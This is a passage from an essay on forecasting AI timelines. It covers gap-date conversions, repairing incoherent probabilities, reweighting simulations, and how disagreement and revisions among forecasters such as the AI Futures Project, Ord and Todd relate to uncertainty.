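Converting in the other direction, by subtracting a gap from a superintelligence forecast to get a date for weak AGI, is riskier. If superintelligence is two years away and we subtract five years, we get a date for weak AGI three years in the past. A short wait for superintelligence can only go with a short gap, so we can't treat the two as independent. Some milestones also have no fixed order. An Automated Coder could come before or after weak AGI, so we have to allow the gap between them to be negative.

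In its mid-2026 forecast of the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project combines evidence from METR's time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. The group converts each of these into a date for the Automated Coder, then averages the dates using weights that each forecaster chooses.

For coding uplift, the simplest version assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

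All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if three people had made the estimates separately. The group acknowledges that its existing views may have unconsciously influenced its choice of parameters.

### Moving to the nearest coherent forecast

A forecaster's answers can conflict even when the questions match. Suppose a forecaster gives weak AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, superintelligence a 50% chance of following within three years if it does, and superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2033. The first two answers imply a 60% × 50% = 30% chance that weak AGI arrives by the end of 2030 and superintelligence follows within three years. Superintelligence would then have arrived by the end of 2033, so its chance by that date must be at least 30%, not 20%. It could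 be higher, because superintelligence could also arrive by then after a longer gap or a later weak AGI.

Osherson and Vardi's general remedy, proposed in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (2006), is to replace the estimates with the coherent set that best represents them. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017), a philosophy blog post, traces their method to a principle of "minimal mutilation", which is to change the original numbers as little as possible. In practice, this usually means minimizing the sum of the squared changes.

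The 30% chance of an early weak AGI followed by superintelligence within three years conflicts with the 20% chance of superintelligence by 2033, because the first can't be higher than the second. The smallest change that fixes this is to set both to 25%. The 60% for weak AGI can stay as it is.

The table gives the total squared error for these two probabilities in each possible outcome. It leaves out the error for the 60%, which is the same before and after the repair.

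| By the end of 2033 | Original, 30% and 20% | Repaired, both 25% | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence has not arrived | 0.130 | 0.125 | 0.005 |
| It has arrived, but not by the fast route | 0.730 | 0.625 | 0.105 |
| It has arrived by the fast route | 1.130 | 1.125 | 0.005 |

The repair lowers the error in every outcome, in line with the theorem of Predd and colleagues that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower error in every outcome. In *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) prove that the nearest coherent forecast is unique and restate the theorem with a minimum improvement. For squared error, this minimum is the sum of the squared changes, here 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. Two of the three outcomes improve by exactly that much.

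The nearest forecast changes slightly under a different scoring rule. Squared error moves both numbers to 25%, the ordinary average of 30% and 20%. The logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, moves both to 24.7%, which comes from the geometric mean of their odds. The repair treats the two numbers as two opinions about the same event, so it again involves choosing a pooling rule. That choice matters more for small probabilities. If the two numbers were 10% and 0.1%, squared error would give about 5% and the logarithmic score about 1%.

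The repair also lowers the forecaster's stated 50% chance that superintelligence follows weak AGI within three years to 42%, because weak AGI has a 60% chance and the fast route has 25%. A forecaster who is surer of the 50% could keep it and adjust the other two stated numbers, or could adjust all three. The table shows the result of minimizing the squared changes in each case.

| What the forecaster adjusts | Weak AGI by 2030 | Superintelligence within three years, if so | Superintelligence by 2033 |
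|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (incoherent) | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| The fast route and the 2033 forecast | 60% | 42% | 25% |
| Weak AGI and the 2033 forecast | 56% | 50% | 28% |
| All three stated numbers | 57% | 46% | 26% |

All three repairs are coherent, but only the first improves the score in every outcome. If weak AGI arrives by 2030 but superintelligence arrives after 2033, the other two score worse than the original forecast on weak AGI, the fast route and the 2033 forecast taken together. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) explains that when the constraints involve only addition and subtraction, there is a unique repair that is guaranteed to improve the score. Constraints on conditional probabilities involve multiplication. Collins and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to repair such probabilities in this way, and used numerical optimization to do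 it.

None of this shows which number was wrong. Averaging the two makes sense when the forecaster has no idea which it was, but a forecaster who chose the 20% in a few seconds and spent a day on the gap should mostly change the 20%. Hess and Levine allow for this with weights. If the 30% gets three times the weight of the 20%, both become 27.5%.

*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* points out that repairing each person's forecast before pooling can give a different answer from pooling first. Suppose we combine our forecaster's 30% and 20% with a colleague's coherent 10% and 40%. Repairing first gives averages of 17.5% and 32.5%. Pooling first gives 20% and 30%, which are coherent, so the forecaster's mistake is hidden but not corrected. It therefore seems better to repair first, ideally by asking the person who made the mistake.

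That may be impossible if the panel is large or its members answered different questions. Osherson and Vardi designed their method for panels whose experts answered only partly overlapping questions. A spreadsheet is enough for two milestones and a few years, but the calculation becomes demanding with many linked events. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, studies how to make it manageable.

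### Changing the weights of simulated histories

Forecasters can avoid incoherence from the start by using a simulation. Each run of the AI Futures Model, for example, is a complete history with a date for every milestone. Someone who disagrees with the model's dates for the first milestone can weight the histories so that those dates match their view.

Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, did this in mid-2026. The model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and chose 60% and 80%. With only three periods, the new weights would be as follows.

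| Automated Coder arrives | Share of the model's runs | Halstead's forecast | Weight of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 70% | 60% | 0.86 |
| From 2030 through 2034 | about 20% | 20% | about 1 |
| Later or never | about 10% | 20% | about 2 |

The forecast of the gap then changes without a separate adjustment. Suppose AI matches top experts within two years of the Automated Coder in 60% of the early runs, 40% of the middle ones and 20% of the late ones (these three figures are invented). The overall chance of such a short gap falls from 52% to 48%, because the late runs, which usually have longer gaps, now count twice as much. This method keeps the relation between the date and the gap that the model produced, whereas Lifland adjusted the two separately and didn't specify how they were related.

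That is an advantage only if the relation is right. One of Halstead's reasons for later dates is that AI's poor judgment or imperfect alignment might hold back automated coding, and the same problems would probably slow research afterward. Changing the weights accounts for this only if the model's late runs are late for a similar reason.

Halstead also changed some of the gaps, using the minimum and maximum lengths described earlier. These limits do not change the date of the Automated Coder, so applying them before or after changing the weights gives the same result.

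The method works badly when the forecaster's probabilities are far from the model's. If 1% of 1,000 runs have a late first milestone and the forecaster thinks the probability is 20%, ten runs will determine a fifth of the forecast. Reweighting also can't add a kind of history that the model never generates. In either case, the forecaster should change the model's assumptions instead.

### Whether coherent forecasts are more accurate

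Repairing an incoherent forecast improves its score, but often only slightly. Coherence would be more useful if it also helped identify good forecasters.

Incoherence is common when the questions are complicated enough. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues had college students estimate the chances of simple and complex weather events. No student's estimates were coherent, although there were coherent numbers close to them.

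In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski and colleagues (2013) adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent and gave more weight to people whose original answers were more coherent. This improved on a simple average by up to 30%. Collins and colleagues, who reanalyzed the data, say the questions were about general knowledge, not the future. Fifty-eight psychology students judged sets of four related statements, such as that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the Moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was.

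In the reanalysis, the weighting alone reduced the average error by as much as 21.4%. It worked better when related statements were far apart in the questionnaire than when they were consecutive. Collins and colleagues think this is because people who know the answer are coherent without trying, while people who are guessing have to remember their earlier guess to stay coherent. For example, someone who is sure about Armstrong will reject Aldrin 60 questions later.

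Coherence is probably a much weaker sign of expertise about AI dates than about facts such as who first walked on the Moon, because nobody knows the date of superintelligence. People can also give coherent answers without trying. In a second set of experiments, on a statistical puzzle, four people answered 50% to every question. Their answers were very inaccurate, but the weighting favored them because they were perfectly coherent. It would also favor someone who enters the same curve for every AI milestone.

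Tests on real forecasts are more encouraging. Collins and colleagues report that weighting by coherence improved sports and economic forecasts in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, and forecasts of a US presidential election in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*. Superforecasters are also more coherent than other forecasters. But in the general-knowledge data, a person's coherence on other topics barely predicted their accuracy on a new one, so coherence on election questions isn't a reason to give a forecaster extra weight on AGI.

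In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested AI forecasters on sets of linked questions. They measured inconsistency as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. One check was the order constraint, that an event can't be more likely than another event it implies. Another was the product rule, that the chance of two events both happening equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first.

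Inconsistency on the product rule correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. For the order constraint, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.21. This suggests that asking people for a date, a gap and the combination of both is a better test of their skill than checking that two dates are in order. But part of the correlation arises because better models are better at both forecasting and staying consistent.

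Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster by asking a model several linked questions and correcting its answers as a trader would correct inconsistent prices. The corrected forecasts were more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but not reliably on other rules, and they weren't reliably more accurate about real events. The models were from 2024 and much weaker forecasters than today's, so the result might differ now.

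Real traders have a stronger incentive to find contradictions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions a company founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months and used up most of the easy profits. Some of that money may have come from prices that contradicted each other, but the total doesn't show how much did, or whether correcting those prices made the market more accurate.

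Repairing inconsistent forecasts is useful mainly because a contradiction shows that at least one of them needs another look. Consistent forecasts can still be wrong. For example, if the forecast date for weak AGI is ten years too early and the forecast gap between weak AGI and superintelligence is ten years too short, a superintelligence date that agrees with both will be wrong too.

### A procedure for a date, a gap and a later date

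The following steps are for a forecaster who has estimated the date of weak AGI, the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence, and, separately, the date of superintelligence. The numbers are invented for illustration.

1. Write down one definition for each milestone, whether the dates are for creation or announcement, and any condition such as "if nobody slows AI down". Make sure the gap starts at the same weak AGI as the date. Revise any forecast that was about something else.
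2. Divide the possible arrival dates of weak AGI into a few periods, including "never". The example uses 30% by the end of 2028, 30% from 2029 through 2032, and 40% for later or never.
3. Choose a year for superintelligence, such as 2033. Use the gap forecast to estimate the chance that superintelligence has arrived by then for each period, allowing the gap to vary with the date. Suppose these chances are 70%, 40% and 5%.
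4. Multiply and add. The chance of superintelligence by the end of 2033 is 21% + 12% + 2% = 35%.
5. Compare this with the separate superintelligence forecast, say 45%. Repeat the comparison for at least two other years, because forecasts can agree at the median and conflict elsewhere. For each year, also check that superintelligence isn't likelier than weak AGI, unless the definitions allow it to come first.
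6. Look for the cause of any difference. Perhaps the 45% included a sudden breakthrough that the gap forecast left out, or the gap forecast included political delays that the 45% ignored. Correct whichever number was wrong.
7. If neither number seems better, meet in the middle at 40% and scale up the chances for the three periods to about 80%, 46% and 6%. Don't apply the nearest-coherent method to the three products and the 45% separately. It would change each of the four numbers by 2.5 points and give 42.5%, and the answer would depend on how many periods one happened to choose.
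8. Keep the whole table, not just the medians, and update it as time passes. If weak AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, remove the first period and scale the other two up to 100%. The chance of superintelligence by 2033 then falls from 40% to about 23%.

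## What disagreement and revision say about the uncertainty

A forecaster can follow all of these steps and still have little idea when superintelligence will arrive. People usually judge how uncertain the dates are by how much forecasters disagree and how often they change their minds. Both are informative, but neither measures uncertainty directly.

### Spread within and between forecasters

Suppose three people forecast the number of years until superintelligence, and all of them take for granted that it will arrive.

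| Forecaster | Mean | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 3 years | 3 years | 9 |
| Goran | 8 years | 6 years | 36 |
| Hana | 19 years | 12 years | 144 |

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. If we combine the three forecasts in an equally weighted linear pool, the pooled mean is 10 years. According to the law of total variance, the pooled variance is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means:

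63 + 44.7 = 107.7.

The pooled variance is 107.7, which gives a standard deviation of 10.4 years. Disagreement contributes 44.7 of the variance, or about 41%. The other 59% is the forecasters' individual uncertainty, which a list of their means doesn't show. If all three settled on a mean of 10 years and stayed as unsure as before, the pooled standard deviation would fall only to 7.9 years.

A forecast that gives "never" some probability has no mean arrival date, but the same split of the variance works for a yes-or-no question. If three people give superintelligence an 80%, 50% and 20% chance of arriving by 2035, the pooled chance is 50% and the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Disagreement between the three accounts for 0.06 of that, or 24%.

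### When forecasters agree too much or too little

Economists have compared the two kinds of spread for decades. *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1987) used a survey that asked American forecasters for both a single number and probabilities. The table gives averages, in percentage points, for 80 regular participants between 1969 and 1981. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two, using the law of total variance.

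| Forecast | One person's standard deviation | Standard deviation between people | Share due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 1.5 quarters ahead | 0.76 | 0.34 | 17% |
| Inflation, 4.5 quarters ahead | 0.86 | 0.70 | 40% |
| GNP growth, 1.5 quarters ahead | 0.81 | 0.39 | 19% |
| GNP growth, 4.5 quarters ahead | 0.98 | 1.14 | 58% |

Someone who took the spread between people's forecasts as the whole uncertainty would usually have been much too confident, especially about the near future. The spread was also a poor guide to changes in uncertainty. When it rose by one percentage point, the average person's own standard deviation rose by only about 0.2 points. Zarnowitz and Lambros suggest that people who feel very unsure have more reason to keep their forecasts close to everyone else's, to avoid being wrong alone. Forecasts that agreed could still share an error, and the group's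 average inflation forecast was too low about three quarters of the time.

Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng explained the difference in a 2010 paper, *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement*. They split each forecasting error into a part specific to the forecaster and a shared part caused by events nobody foresaw. The total uncertainty is then the disagreement plus the variance of the shared part. A war over Taiwan, for example, could cut off the supply of chips and make everybody's AI forecast wrong in the same direction.

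*Disagreement versus uncertainty* (2016) found that the spread of economists' forecasts helps to predict the range of outcomes, as long as the model using that spread is simple enough not to overfit. Economists can fit such a model to decades of outcomes, but we can't yet fit one for superintelligence because there are no past outcomes to use.

AI forecasters also influence each other, and some acknowledge it. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time around people who expected it sooner. Kokotajlo moved his from 2027 to 2028 in early 2025 mainly because of an argument that Lifland and a colleague were developing. Two forecasters who influence each other like this provide less evidence than two independent ones.

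Suppose Farah, Goran and Hana each move their mean halfway toward the group's 10 years without becoming less sure. The pooled standard deviation falls from 10.4 to 8.6 years, although nobody has learned anything about AI. If each of them instead mixes their own forecast half and half with the pooled one, their means move just as far, but they also become less sure, and the pooled standard deviation stays at 10.4 years. Deferring to other people therefore doesn't narrow the pooled forecast if forecasters adopt the others' uncertainty as well as their dates.

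The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt publishes probabilities close to the ones he would hold without deferring to anyone, to limit copying. He says that deferring fully would make his distribution a bit wider and its median somewhat later.

Different definitions, by contrast, make disagreement look too large. Suppose Hana's mean of 19 years is for a later milestone, which she expects eight years after superintelligence as the other two define it. Her mean for their milestone is then 11 years. If her standard deviation stays the same, the pooled standard deviation again falls to 8.6 years. This time the reduction is justified, because part of the disagreement came only from the definitions.

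When a forecaster gives dates for two different events, a reader who sees only the dates might think they came from two people who disagree. In 2025 Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, gave a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, and on the Dwarkesh Podcast he stressed that he meant literally everything people can do remotely. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median for American economic growth above 5% a year as 2055 to 2060.

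### Ord's case for broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that people should adopt "broad timelines", a distribution that gives serious weight to both short and long timelines, instead of choosing between them. His argument has four steps.

1. Well-informed people still disagree about when AI will transform the world, even though they have been updating on the evidence.
2. Nobody is in a good position to judge which of them is right.
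3. Most of these people are individually very unsure.
4. A reasonable distribution is therefore broad, and plans should take the whole of it into account.

The first premise is hard to deny, although the range has narrowed. Before ChatGPT, people with long timelines typically saw no sign that AGI would come within 30 years. By 2026, many of them expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

In support of the second premise, Ord points out that someone who makes a narrow forecast allows little chance that equally well-informed peers see the matter more clearly, although by definition they do about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, so no one person can judge all their evidence. This premise is weaker than the first, because if one group has repeatedly been wrong about AI in the same direction, its members may not be peers in this sense, and giving them less weight would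 be reasonable.

The third premise makes the conclusion fairly robust to that objection. In early 2026 Kokotajlo, who is known for early dates, gave a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% interval, from the 10% to the 90% quantile, ran from 2027 to after 2050. Someone who trusted only Kokotajlo would therefore still have had a broad distribution. Adding forecasts with later dates makes it broader, as the law of total variance implies. Ord suggests that averaging forecasts by Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra would be a reasonable choice, which amounts to a linear pool.

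Ord's median forecast is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. His milestone is AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. One critic objected that such milestones are too vague and may come at different times. Ord replied that a precise milestone, such as automating 99% of remote jobs, would depend on how hard the last 1% is, and that forecasters would still have to predict how it relates to the changes that matter. His reply seems right for planning, but the vague milestone makes his forecast hard to score or compare with others.

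Kokotajlo's forecast in early 2026 implied a 28% chance of expert-level AI during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A plan that assumes expert-level AI will arrive in the most likely term would probably be wrong. Ord also thinks slow projects are worth more than people often assume. A book may take five years to have an effect, but he gave only a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

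Greenblatt agrees that the uncertainty is broad but thinks most people should still plan for early dates. He gives a 25% chance of fully automated AI research and development within two and a half years and 50% within five. He thinks work aimed at an early arrival has more effect because fewer people are doing it, less will have changed by then, and an early arrival is more dangerous. He also expects this work to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at a late arrival would be if AI comes early.

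The disagreement is about value rather than probability. Suppose AI has a 25% chance of arriving early, and work aimed at a late arrival is worth 1 if AI comes late and nothing if it comes early. Work that is useful only if AI comes early is then the better choice if it is worth more than 3 in that case, since 25% × 3 equals 75% × 1. If the early-focused work is also worth 0.5 when AI comes late, the threshold falls from 3 to 1.5. Greenblatt's position therefore depends heavily on how well early-focused work transfers to a late arrival. He concedes that work on improving the long-run future, as opposed to avoiding disaster, might have more effect if AI comes late, though he doubts it.

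### Forecasts in late 2026

Several forecasters moved their dates in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures team's new forecasts, which assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the team had moved in the right direction but somewhat too far. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes a forecast by Patel, a podcaster. Erdil gave his latest view in a debate with other AI researchers that Patel published on 27 November.

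| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures team | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures team | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028, depending on the forecaster |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
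| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The dates forecast by Erdil and the AI Futures team are more than a decade apart, but they are for different milestones, and the two sides' probabilities for the next few years are closer than the dates suggest. As a rough illustration, suppose Erdil's 20% and a typical 50% from the team were about the same event. The pooled chance would be 35%, and disagreement would account for only about 10% of the variance, because each side is itself quite uncertain whether the event will happen.

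Patel's forecast is harder to interpret, because "by 2030" could be a median or a date he is fairly sure of. In 2025 he gave a median of 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does. If 2030 is also a median, it is two years earlier than his 2025 median for a seemingly easier milestone.

Mowshowitz warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, but considers giving it no real chance a clear mistake. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when AI takes longer. In practice this is close to Ord's advice, although Mowshowitz expects AI much sooner.

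Forecasters disagree even when they define the milestone the same way. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* compares Erdil with Matthew Barnett, who also worked at Epoch AI and forecast the same growth milestone. Barnett's median was 2035 to 2040, about 20 years before Erdil's. Erdil emphasized AI's slow progress at acting independently, using common sense and doing physical work. These abilities come easily to people, perhaps because they evolved over such a long time, and may be harder to automate than mathematics or coding. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* describes another disagreement, over whether AI will change the world mainly through superhuman researchers or by automating everyday work.

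Other writers name a similar crux. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) considers the difference between clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. METR's rule of thumb is that when AI succeeds at half of a set of tasks, it completes about a third of them every time, another third sometimes, and the rest never. More attempts help only with the middle third, so a company still needs people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam explains that evaluators need tasks a machine can grade, and these are tidier than real work.

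The Forecasting Research Institute studied the causes of disagreement in its 2022 tournament. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports forecasts for a single AI system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answers expert questions, solves interview-level programming problems and learns Montezuma's Revenge. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. That 14-year gap is small compared with the typical forecaster's 90% interval, which ran from 2035 to 2120 among superforecasters and from 2029 to 2097 among experts.

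One team in the tournament traced its disagreement mainly to what people extrapolated from. Those with early dates relied on the impressive models of the previous year or two, while those with late dates looked at 75 years of AI research, in which many optimistic predictions had failed. Some people in the team discussions also argued for deferring to well-known forecasters and to Metaculus, so some of the agreement wasn't independent.

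These forecasts also depended on how AGI was defined. The superforecasters gave about a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that fully replaces human labor or changes the world as profoundly.

### What a coherent forecaster's revisions look like

Coherent forecasters can't expect to revise a probability in a particular direction. If they expect to say 60% next year, they should say 60% now. But their median date can move later merely because the event hasn't happened yet.

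Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't arrived yet. The table gives a coherent forecast now and after one year.

| | Now | Nothing happens in year 1 (90%) | It arrives in year 1 (10%) | Expected value after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival | Year 7 | Year 8 | Year 1 | Year 7.3 |
| Mean arrival | Year 10 | Year 11 | Year 1 | Year 10 |
| Chance of arrival by year 7 | 52.2% | 46.9% | 100% | 52.2% |

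The mean date and the probability for a fixed date stay the same on average, but the median doesn't. As long as nothing happens, the median moves one year later every year, so the forecaster always says "seven years from now". This forecast is coherent, though people often mock forecasts like it. Counting how often someone moves in each direction is therefore a bad test. A better test is whether changes in the probability for a fixed date average out to zero over many questions.

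Forecasters' views can also change while the median stays the same. In October 2025, the Metaculus crowd's median for weak AGI was September 2027, with quartiles of April 2026 and May 2031. If we again use a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with each side stretched separately to match the quartiles, about 31% of the probability was on dates before mid-2026. If no qualifying system had appeared by then, the median should have moved to the old 66% quantile, or about mid-2029, but it was still September 2027. Unless the change came from a different mix of forecasters, other news must have moved the crowd's median earlier by more than a year and a half.

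The size of forecasters' revisions also sets a minimum for how uncertain they should be. By the law of total variance, a coherent forecaster's variance today equals the variance they expect to have next year plus the variance of the change in their mean. Someone whose mean will typically change by three years over the next year must therefore have a standard deviation of at least three years now. If forecasters who revise that much claim to know the date to within a year, they are overconfident.

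For a yes-or-no question, the squared changes in a coherent forecaster's probability should add up to at most *p*(1 − *p*) on average, where *p* is the first probability given. With a first forecast of 30%, the limit is 0.21. Moving from 30% to 50% and back three times gives 6 × 0.2² = 0.24, which exceeds the limit. One such history could be chance, but a forecaster who regularly exceeds the limit is overreacting to news.

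Opinion about AI may have swung too much in this way. Wiblin describes a pessimistic mood in October 2025 that reversed within about two months, when programmers found that new coding agents could finish substantial projects. Over the same period, the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at the faster rate it had reached in late 2024. This only suggests an overreaction, since a steady trend can still cross a threshold that makes AI much more useful.

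People sometimes revise a forecast without any news. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) first gave a median of early 2031 for the full automation of AI research and development. After thinking more carefully, the commenter moved to slightly later dates and said these views weren't very stable on reflection.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has published an unusually complete history of its forecasts. The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, by which they mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The medians from April 2026 are approximate because the group described that month's change as about a year and a half.

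| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier dates in August 2026. Less than three months later, the team gave this milestone a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland's forecast therefore moved about four years later and then more than four years earlier within 19 months. A coherent forecaster who could expect such changes would have needed a distribution several years wide in April 2025. Lifland's was that wide, so the revisions don't show that he was overconfident.

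Lifland's earlier history looks more like predictable drift. Between 2021 and April 2025, his median went from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going in the same direction would have been one in 16. This is weak evidence because it comes from one person and may reflect a single big surprise about the speed of AI. Still, someone who learns that AI is progressing faster than expected should immediately allow for further fast progress, rather than wait for each new result.

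The changes in 2025 came partly from better modeling. The AI Futures Project reported that the December 2025 model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had, largely because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Actual progress also seemed to support a later forecast. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February 2026 that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July.

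Several newspapers made the revisions look larger than they were. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had explained in April 2025 that 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year, while his median was already 2028. In early 2026 his mode was 2028 and his median was 2030. The mode had moved by one year and the median by between two and three. The AI Futures Project says that *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and others instead compared the old mode with the new model's output with every parameter set to its median. This output can differ considerably from the median of the model's many random runs. It also used Lifland's parameters, although the newspapers presented it as Kokotajlo's view.

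### When both milestones move by the same amount

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland brought forward their medians for both the first and the later milestone by about a year and a half. For the Automated Coder, the first milestone, Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the later milestone, moved by a similar amount (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

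The equal shift in Lifland's two medians suggests that the new evidence was only about the first date, since a general acceleration should have shortened the gap between the dates as well. It doesn't prove this, because the distance between two medians isn't the median gap. Measured from January 2026, his wait for the Automated Coder fell from about six years to four and a half. If all progress had sped up in the same proportion, the three years between his two medians would have shrunk to a little over two, and the later date would have moved by about 2.3 years instead of 1.5.

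Kokotajlo's reasons suggest that two of his changes could have roughly cancelled out. He reduced the doubling time of AI's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, which points to faster progress and probably a shorter gap. But he also reduced the horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, and an easier first milestone tends to mean a longer gap. The same explanation doesn't work for Lifland, who changed the doubling time but apparently not the requirement. He may have thought that the evidence about coding had little bearing on the later stages.

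### The surprise in November 2026

Before November 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. Both then came to think 2027 was likely. Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's report as showing that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November 2026.

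A coherent forecaster will sometimes see a 4% event, so this alone doesn't prove that the model was wrong. But METR's estimate was uncertain, and a forecaster who fully trusted the model would have doubted the estimate. If METR's result was ten times as likely given a true effect of at least 1.7 as given a smaller one, the probability of an effect that large would rise from 4% to only 29%. Lifland and colleagues instead kept only the model's runs that matched the estimate, and these gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. That makes sense only if METR's report is also evidence against the model. The group seems to think it is, since they went on to look for the model's mistakes.

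The group also made simple extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When it matched the model to a smaller effect in May 2026 as well, the model's date moved later. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but most of these methods use data from Anthropic. If those data exaggerate Anthropic's progress, several of the methods will be wrong in the same direction.

Mowshowitz thinks many people who updated on METR's report should have done so earlier. His post on the report, published as thezvi, notes that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, while Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. He argues that anyone who made a major update must have been mistaken before. That doesn't always follow, because an independent assessment is better evidence than a company's claims about itself. But it is a fair criticism of anyone who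 would have predicted roughly what METR found and still waited for the report before updating.

### Who was wrong, and in which direction

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Many of the forecasts came from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

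| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
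| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were too low, but higher than most. According to Todd, the superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and the experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd found that it would have worked well to assume that whatever these leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months.

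The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Todd blames two mistakes for the low forecasts. AI began improving faster in 2024, but Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also did not appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Many people could easily make the same mistakes, so agreement among a panel would not have revealed them.

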